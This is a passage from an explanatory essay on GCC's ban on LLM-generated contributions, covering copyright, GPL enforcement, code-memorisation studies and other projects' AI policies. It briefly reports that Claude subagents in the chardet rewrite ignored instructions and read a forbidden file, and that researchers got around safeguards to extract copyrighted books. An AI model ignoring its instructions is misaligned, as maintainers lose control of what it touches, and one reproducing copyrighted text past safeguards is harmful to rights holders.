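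The Copyright Office initially registered Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in full in 2022. FSFE recounts that the Office excluded the images only after it learned that Kashtanova had made them with Midjourney.

If the FSF registered a version of GCC containing the example file, it could likewise limit its claim to the handwritten code. It might treat 40 generated lines as trivial in a program as large as GCC. Excluding 600 generated lines would be safer, but the FSF would first have to know about them. The "Assisted-by:" tag helps, but the patches Christopher Albert developed with AI tools before April carried no public mention of AI.

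An honest mistake should not invalidate the registration, because a US court can disregard a registration for an error only if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. But a company that found undisclosed generated code could still use it to make a lawsuit slower and more expensive. The owner might have to go through years of commits to show which lines people wrote. GCC's ban avoids much of this work, which is a better argument for the ban than any danger to the licence on the rest of the compiler.

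### Does unowned code undermine the whole licence?

lechynte makes the strong version of the claim, that code without a human author "undermines the entire enforcement chain" of the GPL. For a program like GCC, this is wrong. Someone who sues over GCC has to prove ownership of the code they are suing over, not of every line in the compiler.

The GNU Project's own practice is the best evidence against the claim. The project accepts public-domain disclaimers from contributors who are reluctant to assign their copyright, and it tells maintainers to ask for a disclaimer from the outset when a change is small or medium-sized. It explains that a disclaimer "is enough to let us use the text".

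The GNU Project has therefore planned for unowned code inside GPL programs, and accepts that it cannot enforce the licence for that code alone. Disclaimed code comes from a known person who says that they wrote it, while nobody can give the same assurance about where an LLM's output came from. That difference concerns the risk of copying, not the lack of an owner.

The GPLv3 also allows parts of a program to have fewer restrictions than the whole. Under section 7, contributors can grant extra permissions for code they add. Others may then use that code separately under those permissions, "but the entire Program remains governed by this License". Section 7 is about copyrighted code, but its reasoning applies equally well to code without copyright.

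FSFE warns, however, that nobody can apply licence terms, including copyleft, to software that is not copyrightable at all. It therefore advises developers to design the structure of their programs themselves rather than have an LLM produce a complete program. lechynte's claim is much closer to the truth for a program that an LLM wrote almost entirely.

Generated code could also weaken the GPLv3's protection against patents. Under section 11, each "contributor" grants users a licence to the patents they need to use its version of the program. But the section defines a contributor as a copyright holder. If a company owns a patent on an optimisation and its only contribution to GCC is generated code for that optimisation, it might not count as a contributor, and users might have no express patent licence from it. This case is probably rare, and section 10 bars anyone who uses the licence from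 bringing patent suits over the program.

### Would unowned code be free anyway?

In *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, the programmer Graham Lee argues that unowned code poses little risk to projects. If nobody holds the copyright in generated code, he reasons, nobody can use copyright to take away its users' freedom. If the person who prompted the LLM holds the copyright, they can release the code under a licence that protects that freedom.

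Lee is right about the code as it stands in GCC, which everyone could go on copying and changing. But the GPLv3 is a copyleft licence, meant to stop people from closing off improved versions as well. If the 600-line optimisation had no copyright, a company could fix its faults, make it twice as fast and sell the improved version without the source. The company's improvements would have copyright, and its customers would have no right to study or change them.

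Projects that use permissive licences lose much less than GPL projects if some of their code turns out to have no copyright. The MIT licence, for example, lets people put code in closed programs as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text, so an MIT project would lose little more than the right to insist on those notices. A GPL project would lose its power to keep improved versions of that code free.

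### The Conservancy and the FSF

In *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy advises developers not to jump to conclusions about the "legal significance" of generated code or about whether LLMs "ruin copyleft". Here "legal significance" means legal consequences in general, not the GNU Project's 15-line threshold. The Conservancy says that many legal questions remain open and promises to publish more.

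The Conservancy is more definite about the code that developers give an LLM. Developers usually ask a coding tool to change an existing program. The Conservancy says that if the program has a copyleft licence, both copyright and the licence's contractual terms require the change to have the same licence.

This could narrow the gap for GCC. An agent that writes a new optimisation will probably read similar functions in the compiler and imitate them. If its 40 lines reproduce protected expression from those functions, the owners of that code have a claim on the result, and a company could not safely take it. But the owners would have no copyright claim on lines that contain none of their protected expression, even if the agent wrote them after reading GCC. The contract argument has not yet had a clear test, and the Conservancy has a stake in it as the plaintiff in the Vizio case.

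The Software Freedom Conservancy also calls "Copyleft Everything" the safest approach, and notes that nothing stops people from putting a copyleft licence on work they generate. This is compatible with FSFE's warning that nobody can license uncopyrightable code. A GPL notice cannot create copyright in lines that have none, but it protects whatever a person contributed and may have some force in countries that protect computer-generated works.

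The Conservancy supports project leaders who refuse all generated contributions, but it does not think bans are enough. In *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026), it explains that the committee behind the recommendations no longer thought outright bans were a good strategy on their own.

The FSF wrote the GPLv3, so its view of generated code would be especially important, but its statements in 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with related questions. Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, ran a session at the 2025 GNU Tools Cauldron, a conference for developers of GCC and related tools. His announcement included "Licensing challenges in accepting LLM-generated source code" among the suggested discussion topics (Siewicz, 2025). The FSF therefore knew about the problem before GCC began to draft its policy.

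Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports that in March 2026 the FSF urged Anthropic and other companies to share their LLMs freely with users. The FSF added that if it ever joined a lawsuit over its own copyrights, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". That statement was about the material companies use to train LLMs, so it does not settle whether a GPL program should accept the code that LLMs produce.

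### The chardet rewrite

A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, shows what can happen when an LLM writes nearly all of a program. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which is less strict than the GPL but still requires modified versions of the library to remain free software. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it since 2012, wanted to get it into Python's standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the MIT licence.

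Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Pilgrim argued that the maintainers knew the old code too well to call the new version independent, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

In reply, Blanchard described starting from an empty repository and telling Claude not to use any code under the GPL or LGPL (*chardet rewrite controversy*). Blanchard then ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores layout and variable names, on successive versions of the library. Most consecutive earlier versions were more than 80% similar, but versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 had an average similarity of 0.04%. A separate check found no surviving lines by Pilgrim.

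Blanchard also described the weak points. Claude had seen chardet in its training data and could explain much of the old design from memory, though with mistakes. During the rewrite, some of Claude's subagents ignored the instructions and read an old 567-line file. By then the new detection code was finished, and Blanchard had written 510 of the old file's lines.

Low similarity does not prove that the new version is independent. Corbet notes that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would look very different, but most people would still call it derived from the original. In a "clean room" rewrite, programmers who have never seen the original write a replacement from a description. Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, said there was "nothing 'clean'" about an LLM that had taken in the code it was asked to rewrite, according to *AI can rewrite open source code*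 (2026).

Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence. He wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from the old versions in the new one. Looking for copied expression is a better legal test than asking whether the developers used a clean room. A clean room makes it easier to prove that code is independent, but copyright law does not require one. Unless someone finds protected material in version 7.0.0, Pilgrim's case looks weak.

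Even so, Blanchard may own very little of the new code. Blanchard designed and reviewed it but "did not write the code by hand", and the US Copyright Office does not treat prompting or reviewing as authorship. Commenters on Corbet's article pointed out that this hardly matters to a project under the MIT licence. If Blanchard had chosen the GPLv3, a company could probably have taken most of the library, improved it and kept the improvements closed. lechynte's claim about the enforcement chain is largely correct for a program like that.

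GCC's ban prevents the compiler from gradually becoming such a program. It doesn't stop an outsider from having an LLM rewrite GCC and releasing the result under another licence, because that person never has to send GCC a patch. Rewriting GCC would be a far larger job than rewriting chardet, whose new version has about 4,000 lines of Python and took five days. But if such rewrites are lawful, Corbet writes, the future of copyleft "looks even dimmer than it did before".

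## Could generated code be a copy of someone else's?

GCC loses some of its power to enforce the GPLv3 when it includes code that nobody owns. Code that an LLM has copied from another program is a more serious problem, because GCC may have no right to distribute it at all. When researchers used ordinary prompts to ask LLMs for single functions, roughly 1% to 3% of the results closely matched existing code. The person who submits such a function usually has no way of knowing that it matches.

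### How an LLM reproduces its training text

Training adjusts an LLM's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce the real continuation when given the start of a training text. If the same sorting function appears in hundreds of public projects, training reinforces the same continuation hundreds of times. The model may become far more likely to produce that exact text than any other version of the function, and a prompt that resembles the first lines can then lead it to output the rest. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorisation roughly this way, as an unusually high probability on particular sequences from the training data.

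An LLM doesn't store source files that a user could search, and researchers usually can't find where in the model a memorised text is stored. The programmer sees only a function that fits the request, often without an author's name or a licence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns companies that developers can't reliably tell new code from a partial copy of someone else's.

In the United States, a person can be liable for infringing copyright without realising it, although a court may then reduce the damages.

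### Nobody's code and somebody else's code

*Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) treats the copyright status of generated code and the infringement of other people's rights as separate problems. Suppose an LLM generates a 60-line function for GCC. If the function is new, perhaps nobody owns it, in which case GCC can distribute it but can't stop a company from using it in a closed program. If the LLM reproduced the function from a company's program, the company owns it and GCC needs permission.

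A contributor who heavily rewrites new code gains a copyright in the rewritten parts. But rewriting copied code doesn't remove the original owner's rights in any protected text that remains. GCC would have to comply with the owner's licence, get permission, or delete the function and have someone write a replacement independently.

### Can a contributor vouch for an LLM's code?

Wakely raised this problem on the GCC mailing list on 17 April, in reply to Albert's argument that a human should take full responsibility for each patch. Wakely asked how that human could attest that the LLM had not reproduced another project's code almost verbatim. He argued that people who write code themselves know they didn't copy it, but with an LLM "you just have to trust that it isn't spitting out copyrighted material".

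Albert agreed the risk existed but considered it manageable. By signing the DCO, he certified that he had the right to submit the code, whether he had typed, pasted or generated it. Someone who pastes code from another project without checking creates the same problem, and GCC deals with that by putting the legal burden on the signer.

Wakely did not accept the comparison, because people who paste code know they have done so. He asked, "If the LLM copied it from elsewhere, how would you know?" He wrote that anyone who asserts that their LLM-generated code contains no copied training data is "making a claim they can't back up".

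Albert also argued that copying was unlikely. He cited a GitHub study that found 41 recitations of training data in 453,780 suggestions, and wrote that almost all were common code. Because GCC is so specialised, he expected that if a modern LLM reproduced anything, it would be GCC itself or another free compiler. If someone noticed a copied passage, he argued, the project could add an attribution or rewrite it. He considered the risk very low and, as the person signing off, was willing to take it. Wakely replied, "That doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it." Albert answered that both had made their point, and that this summed up the conflict GCC had to navigate.

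Wakely is right about what the signer can know, because a person who pastes code at least knows there is a source to check. The DCO's first clause further weakens Albert's argument, because the signer says they have the right to submit the code, without the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge".

But Wakely overstates how well people know where their own work comes from. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier song in "My Sweet Lord". Programmers can also remember another project's code without remembering where they saw it, and GCC has always accepted their signatures.

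Albert's willingness to take the risk doesn't fully protect GCC, because the owner of copied code could sue the FSF, a Linux distributor or anyone else who distributes the compiler, whatever Albert had signed. The project therefore has its own reasons to ask how often LLMs copy code.

### The two studies in the argument

GitHub (2021) ran the study that Albert cited, on an early version of its own product, Copilot. Nearly 300 employees had used the tool in an internal trial. A GitHub engineer searched the Python suggestions for overlaps of at least 60 "words" (counting punctuation), or about six average lines of code, with the training data.

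The search flagged 473 suggestions. The engineer removed near-duplicates, which left 185, then excluded 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists or obvious ways of doing something. The remaining 41 were about 0.009% of all suggestions, or one for every ten weeks a developer used the tool.

Wakely dismissed this as the seller vouching for its own tool. The study is also five years old, covers only Python and excludes shorter overlaps. Its rate is per suggestion, and a suggestion may be just a line or two, so the rate for whole functions could be much higher.

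Albert's reading of the 41 cases is only partly right. In 35 of them, the text appeared in more than 100 files, and GitHub concluded that Copilot mostly repeats text that many people already repeat. But the engineer had already excluded the most routine code, and common text can still have a copyright owner. One of the 41 was the GNU General Public License, which is copyrighted by the FSF and appeared more than 700,000 times during Copilot's training.

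The study also supports Wakely's main point. Its author wrote that people know when they are quoting, and wanted Copilot to tell users when it was quoting.

As counter-evidence, Wakely cited *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four commercial LLMs the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4%. The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments, on eleven books still in copyright, recovered a tenth of a book or less.

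Another participant on the GCC mailing list objected that the researchers had asked for verbatim text, and doubted that the LLM was to blame. This person added that GCC should certainly refuse patches from people who deliberately prompt for copyrighted code. The objection is sound, because the experiment shows that commercial LLMs contain long copyrighted texts but can't show how often they reproduce one when a programmer asks for a bug fix.

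### How often LLMs copy code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test much closer to GCC's work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from open source Python projects. OpenAI had one LLM question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the bugs, over as many as 15 turns each. All three reproduced parts of some of the original human fixes, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

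The questioner was again asking for memorised text. OpenAI also found an example in ordinary use. While fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that a later version had added a parameter. Copyright doesn't protect a fact like that, but the example shows that an LLM can draw on its memory of a project without being asked.

The best evidence of how often generated code closely matches existing code comes from *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 7,347 Java functions from 146 copyleft projects, gave GPT-4 each function's first line and description, and asked five times for the rest. They compared the results with the originals using the plagiarism detector JPlag, and treated a similarity above 70% as suspicious. The average similarity across the five attempts was above 70% for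 1.48% of the functions, and the closest attempt was above 70% for 3.35%.

When the prompt also included the rest of the file section containing the function, those figures rose to 9.73% and 19.50%. Some of this increase may not come from copying, because the surrounding code limits how anyone could write the missing function. Colombo and colleagues did not measure how closely an independent programmer's version would have matched the original.

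*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to rule out coincidental matches. It first studied how similar an LLM's code gets to functions the LLM has never seen, then counted only matches too close for independent creation to explain. Among 14 LLMs writing Python, even the top performers produced such matches 0.88% to 2.01% of the time. Most of the LLMs gave no licence information when the matching code was copyleft.

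*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control, comparing four open LLMs with earlier versions of the same models that had not yet gone through the training stage being studied. If only the later version could complete a function, it had probably learned that function from the data. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. For another 0.3% to 3.4%, they produced code that behaved like the original but was worded differently, and this rate was highest for C and Rust. The study did not test C++, the main language of GCC's source code.

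The second group matters less to GCC because a function that computes the same result with different code often doesn't infringe copyright, unless it also keeps the original's creative structure.

None of these researchers tested patches for GCC, and they used older LLMs than those available at the end of 2026. Their results still support Albert's view that copying is uncommon, but they contradict his figure of 0.009%. At a rate of 1%, about ten of every thousand generated functions GCC accepted would closely match existing code.

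Many of those ten would probably match GCC. In the 2021 study, Copilot mostly reproduced existing code when a file was nearly empty. Colombo and colleagues found more copying when the prompt was full of code from a well-known project. An agent working on GCC is in the second situation because its prompt contains GCC files that LLMs have almost certainly seen in training. Albert's guess is therefore reasonable. Copying GCC code within the compiler does little harm because that code already has the right licence.

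### Why a similarity check can't clear a patch

A contributor could search for matches before submitting a patch. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches the web for code resembling Copilot's output and reports the licence. A match gives the contributor something specific to investigate. Finding no match proves much less, because no search covers every program and closed source code can't be searched.

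In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects and gave them full access to the original source. In the main experiment, 42 of 54 rewrites still scored below 25% similarity on JPlag.

The scores were also unstable. The researchers ran each combination of project and agent three times with the same prompt, and in 7 of 18 combinations some runs scored below 25% and others above it. They then looked for other traces of the original, such as distinctive constants and the outside libraries a program uses. These traces distinguished the rewrites from programs the researchers had written independently no better than chance.

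A contributor therefore can't answer Wakely's question by attaching a similarity score, which GCC's policy doesn't require anyway. The low-scoring rewrites didn't necessarily all infringe copyright, since an agent can read a program without reproducing anything protected.

### Licences that conflict with the GPLv3

If a patch contains copied code, the consequences depend on the licence of the original. GCC can include code under the MIT licence or the modern BSD licences as long as it keeps the copyright notices. Code under "GPL version 2 or later" is also compatible, because GCC can choose version 3. If an LLM drops the notices, the copy still infringes, but GCC can fix this by putting them back, as Albert suggested.

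GCC would need the owner's permission to keep code under version 2 *only*, and would otherwise have to remove it, because nobody can satisfy both version 2 and version 3. Version 2 requires the whole combined program to stay under version 2 and forbids further restrictions. Version 3 requires the whole program to be under version 3, which has conditions that version 2 lacks. GCC would also need permission to keep proprietary code or code published without any licence.

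Albert thought that the only free compilers that could cause such a conflict were GPLv2-only projects "such as legacy Open64". But that category also includes OpenJDK, which has a Java compiler under active development. Most of the Linux kernel is GPLv2-only too. The kernel isn't a compiler, but it contains a great deal of widely copied C code for general tasks that GCC also needs to do, such as sorting and managing memory.

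### Why the runtime libraries are more sensitive

Most of GCC stays on the programmer's computer, but parts of its runtime libraries end up in the programs it compiles. These libraries include libgcc, which supplies operations that some processors lack, and libstdc++, the C++ library that Wakely works on. The Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ* explains that if these libraries were under the plain GPL, every program compiled with GCC would have to be under the GPL too.

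Stallman foresaw this when he wrote the first GCC and added an exception, according to *Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception* (2009). The current exception lets people distribute programs compiled with GCC under any licence, provided they did not combine GCC with incompatible software while compiling.

SPDX's *GCC Runtime Library exception 3.1* reproduces the text of the exception, which covers a file only if its copyright holder has placed a notice there. An LLM or a contributor cannot grant the exception for somebody else's code. Suppose an LLM reproduces 40 lines of a GPLv3 mathematics library in libstdc++. The lines would be fine in the compiler, because their licence is compatible with GCC's, but in libstdc++ they could end up in a company's closed program. The owner of the mathematics library could then demand that the company follow the GPL or stop selling the program,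 even though the company had only used GCC.

| Where the copied code comes from | In the compiler | In a runtime library |
|---|---|---|
| An MIT-licensed project | Allowed with the notices | Allowed, but users' programs may also need the notices |
| Another GPLv3 project | Allowed with the notices | Conflict, unless the owner grants the exception |
| GCC's own compiler | Allowed | Conflict, unless the FSF or the contributor who owns it grants the exception |
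| A GPLv2-only project | Conflict | Conflict |
| A proprietary program | Not allowed without permission | Not allowed without permission |

The third row weakens Albert's argument that an LLM would mostly reproduce GCC itself. The FSF could extend the exception to code it owns, but many contributors have kept their copyright since 2021, and GCC would have to ask each of them to do the same.

The damage would also be harder to repair. GCC can delete a copied function from the compiler in its next release, but if the function is in a runtime library, everyone who has distributed a program containing it may have to recompile that program. Neither Wakely nor Albert mentioned the runtime libraries in their exchange. GCC's policy has no stricter rule for them, so a libgcc maintainer may accept a six-line generated fix, just as a compiler maintainer may.

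### Would the AI companies pay?

A Hacker News commenter on GCC's ban argued that copying is not a problem in practice, because AI companies filter their output and offer paying customers an indemnity, a promise to cover copyright claims against them. Commenters quoted Microsoft's promise to defend commercial customers and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customers used the product's filters.

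Volunteers often get much less legal protection. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of nine AI coding tools as of February 2026. OpenAI's indemnity covered enterprise customers, unless they had switched off or ignored the filtering features. GitHub's Copilot terms made users responsible for checking that a suggestion infringed nobody's rights. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains instead required users to cover the company against certain claims.

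Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. If those terms applied to the free subscriptions that O'Donell advertised in June, a maintainer who had paid nothing could recover at most $100.

Even a generous indemnity from an AI company would do little for GCC. It is a contract with the company's customer, so it might cover a contributor's employer but would not normally cover the FSF, the Linux distributors or the people who compile programs with GCC. It also pays money without giving anyone a licence to use the copied code, so GCC would still have to remove that code.

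### The lawsuits so far

Most of the lawsuits are about whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, judges in two US cases, *Bartz* against Anthropic and *Kadrey* against Meta, found that training can be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The writers who sued had not offered convincing evidence in either case that the LLM could output substantial parts of their books.

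Rulings on training do not settle whether a particular patch is lawful. A finding that training is fair use would not give GCC the right to distribute a function that the LLM has copied, and a patch that reproduces nothing protected is not a copy even if training is unlawful.

Cases about output are more relevant to GCC. In Germany, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because, when asked, ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost exactly. The court held that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

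In a US class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced open source code without attribution. In the main ruling, in 2024, the judge dismissed a claim about missing copyright notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code, but allowed a claim for breach of open source licences to continue. heise online's *Autocomplete* reports that the court ruled for the companies, which overstates that ruling.

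## How does GCC's rule compare with those of other projects?

GCC's ban falls between the strictest and the most permissive rules in open source. Zig, a younger compiler project, bans almost all use of LLMs. LLVM, GCC's main rival, accepts generated code of any length from a contributor who can take responsibility for it. GCC's ban is most similar to that of the machine emulator QEMU, from which it seems to have taken much of its wording.

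*GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code* ("GCC adopts a policy banning code contributions"), an article on the French site Developpez.com, groups GCC with Zig, the Ladybird browser and the game engine Godot, and gives the poor quality of AI-generated code as the recurring reason. The grouping is misleading because the other three projects worry mainly about whom they can trust and how much they can review, and Ladybird doesn't ban AI-generated code at all.

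### Zig, Ladybird and Godot

Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans all LLM-generated code and prose, even a one-line fix, and forbids nearly everything that GCC permits as "Personal Use". Contributors may not paraphrase an LLM's output, use an LLM to correct their spelling or find bugs, or share the results of brainstorming with one. They also may not discuss chatbots in the project's own spaces. People who don't write English can post in their own language, and readers can translate it. In April, Willison (2026) quoted a shorter version of the rules that covered only issues, pull requests (proposed changes) and comments on the bug tracker.

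Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains the project's ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Helping a newcomer finish a first patch often takes longer than writing the change oneself, but Zig's developers do it as a bet that the person will become a trusted regular. Cro says most LLM-based contributions were bad bets. Some didn't compile, some first patches ran to 10,000 lines, and some authors who denied using an LLM then relayed its mistakes during review. He accepts that a good contributor could use an LLM, but sees no reason to take the risk while Zig has more other contributors than it can handle. His argument doesn't involve copyright, so a court ruling that settled who owns generated code would give GCC a reason to reconsider its ban but wouldn't affect Zig's.

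Ladybird changed its rules on 5 June 2026. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, announced that only the project's maintainers would be able to submit code and that the project would close all open public pull requests. A large patch used to take effort, which was a fair sign of good faith. AI tools now produce large patches with little effort, and a browser is an attractive target for anyone who wants to slip in a vulnerability. But Ladybird's maintainers use AI tools every day, and Kling considers it "beside the point" whether someone typed the code by hand. Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests* quotes Kling's earlier account of using two coding agents to translate the browser's JavaScript engine into Rust, which produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Ladybird's rule lets a maintainer submit a patch like that, whereas GCC would have to decline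 it even from its most senior maintainer. GCC will still consider a handwritten patch from a stranger, which Ladybird no longer accepts.

Godot's rule is closer to GCC's. Godot (2026) announced that it would prohibit using AI to generate "substantial pieces of code" and limit AI assistance to menial tasks, such as code completion or find and replace. Contributors must disclose any AI use in writing code and may not send maintainers AI-generated text, except for machine translation. Godot already bans people from its repository for using autonomous agents or for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write code with little human attention. Under the announced rules, newcomers, defined as people with three or fewer accepted pull requests, also need permission to start new features or major rewrites.

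Godot's reasons resemble Zig's. Godot has too few reviewers, and they volunteer partly because their comments help train future maintainers. An LLM doesn't learn from those comments, so reviewing its code feels pointless. The project also doubts that heavy users of AI understand their code well enough to fix it.

GCC and Godot would therefore accept different code. A clever six-line fix from an LLM can enter GCC, because copyright is unlikely to protect six lines. Godot would probably reject it, because devising the fix isn't menial work. Godot has also announced no exception for tests, so it would presumably refuse the 200-line generated test that a GCC maintainer may accept.

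Godot has an older, more general copyright rule. As of mid-July, its *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI use and prohibited only contributions made entirely by AI. They treat generated code like anything else "you took from somewhere else", so the contributor must check its licence. Godot can't accept GPL code because parts of the engine end up inside the games people make with it. GCC's runtime libraries have much the same problem.

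Another compiler project gave reasons like Godot's a week after GCC's announcement. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, reported that five teams had agreed on rules for the main Rust repository, which contains the Rust compiler. Nelson had seen LLMs cause three problems, none of them about copyright: polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it, reviewers have even less time to spare, and people waste that time by pasting messages to and from a chatbot. Nelson stressed that the policy is not the Rust project's official position on LLMs and does not apply to all of its repositories.

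### QEMU's ban and the attempt to relax it

QEMU's *Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* (2025) introduced the project's ban in June 2025, thirteen months before GCC's. QEMU declines any contribution it believes to "include or derive from" AI-generated content. People may still use AI for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as the output stays out of the patch. GCC's policy uses the same verb, "decline", the same two tests (inclusion and derivation), and a very similar exemption. GCC's working group had listed QEMU's policy among its examples, so GCC probably borrowed the wording.

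Unlike GCC, QEMU also explained its reasons. To sign the DCO, contributors have to understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and QEMU considered the status of AI output too unsettled for that. Much of the training material has restrictive terms, and even a model trained only on open source code would have learned from code under licences that conflict with QEMU's. The project couldn't see how anyone could honestly sign the second or third clause of the DCO, which cover code from earlier work or from another person. It didn't discuss the first clause, which covers code the signer created in whole or in part, although a contributor who had worked closely with an LLM would choose that one.

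By May 2026 some QEMU developers wanted a looser rule. Bonzini (2026), in *Relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, proposed to allow AI in four kinds of change:

- mechanical edits
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and code comments
- tests

In his explanation, based largely on a text by Kevin Wolf, Bonzini still treats accidental copying as an open legal question. He and Wolf thought serious legal trouble was less likely than before, because projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into any. But they thought even an unfounded dispute could distract a group of volunteers for years, so they wanted QEMU to allow AI only where copied code would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread. They also wanted to limit reviewers' work, and thought the same restrictions would do that.

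This is the clearest published argument for a policy shaped like GCC's. It gives a reason for exempting tests, which GCC did two months later without giving one. It also shows that developers of a similar project were already discussing how easily code can be removed, which lechynte offered as GCC's reason. We can only guess whether GCC's working group reasoned the same way.

QEMU's proposal allows more than GCC's policy does. It permits AI-generated documentation, which GCC's ban probably covers. It also lets a maintainer agree in advance to consider a large generated change as an experiment, whereas GCC maintainers have no such discretion outside the test suite.

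Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that discretion. Maydell argued that if the aim is to save maintainers work, a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for more of it, but that if the aim is to limit the damage from copied code, no individual should be able to waive the limit, because the whole project bears the risk. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code too specific to QEMU to be a likely copy of anything. Christopher Albert had made a similar argument about GCC in April. It is reasonable to guess that such code is unlikely to be copied, but that doesn't settle Maydell's point about who should decide.

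Maydell was also unenthusiastic about generated documentation, because only human readers can catch a mistake in a manual, whereas code at least has to compile and pass tests. Comments and manuals should also record what the developers intended, which an LLM can't recover from the code. Tsirkin was much keener, because many contributors are not native English speakers and an LLM would improve their written English.

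The proposal doesn't seem to have replaced QEMU's ban. The QEMU entry on Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of AI contribution policies, was checked on 12 October 2026 and still quoted the original rule.

A ban on generated code also doesn't address bug reports, which are a large part of the workload. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a sharp rise in reports to QEMU's bug tracker from about March 2026, when LLMs became much better at finding security faults. One account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and its point was that QEMU can abort when given corrupted data. QEMU's ban doesn't apply to such reports because they aren't code contributions. GCC's ban doesn't cover them either, but Zig forbids using LLMs to look for bugs.

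### Other strict rules

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, adopted its ban more than two years before GCC. Górny (2024) announced that its council had voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. That wording is broader than GCC's because it has no lower limit on size and, read literally, covers a handwritten patch whose author asked a chatbot for advice. Gentoo's stated concerns are copyright, ethics and quality. Heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists wasted energy, the treatment of IT workers, spam and fraud among the ethical objections. Górny also feared that contributors would not use LLMs carefully enough, since the tools are good at producing "plausible-looking nonsense".

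Gentoo can reconsider its ban if someone shows that a particular tool avoids all three concerns. GCC has instead set a date for reviewing its ban, which applies to all tools alike. Training an LLM only on GPL-compatible code would remove much of the risk of an incompatible licence, but GCC would still have to decline a 60-line optimisation generated by that LLM.

Servo, a browser engine, bans content from LLMs "or other probabilistic tools" in code, documentation and issues, according to the catalogue Open Source Says No. GCC's policy mentions only *large* language models, which leaves a small gap that Servo's wording avoids.

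Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts free software projects, including Zig, has a rule often described as a ban on AI code, but the rule restricts which projects it hosts, not which patches those projects accept. *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that members approved the rule by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, in a vote that closed on 22 July. About half of those eligible took part. Codeberg will no longer host projects that "mostly consist of" code written by generative AI. It adopted the rule for financial reasons. Storage drives that used to cost it about €700 each now cost €3,700, and quickly generated projects were using up its disk space and its capacity for automated builds. A project on Codeberg may still accept LLM-generated patches as long as people wrote most of its code, so Codeberg's rule would allow many patches that GCC refuses.

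In autumn 2026, after a September discussion on the QGIS developers' mailing list, *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed replacing the existing AI policy of QGIS, a program for making and analysing maps, with a strict "NOT ALLOWED". Libreboot, which makes free firmware for starting up computers, relaxed its rule instead. *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (Linuxiac, 2026) reported on 22 November that the project had replaced a total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated contributions and allowing exceptions where necessary. GCC's wording is provisional, so its rule could also become stricter or looser.

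### LLVM accepts what GCC refuses

LLVM is the most important comparison for GCC because it includes Clang, the main alternative for compiling C and C++, and the two projects compete for contributors with the same rare skills. LLVM's policy requires a human in the loop, who must review the generated code and be able to answer for it. LLVM therefore lets someone submit a 60-line optimisation written by an LLM if they have studied it carefully and can defend every line, but GCC has to decline the same patch.

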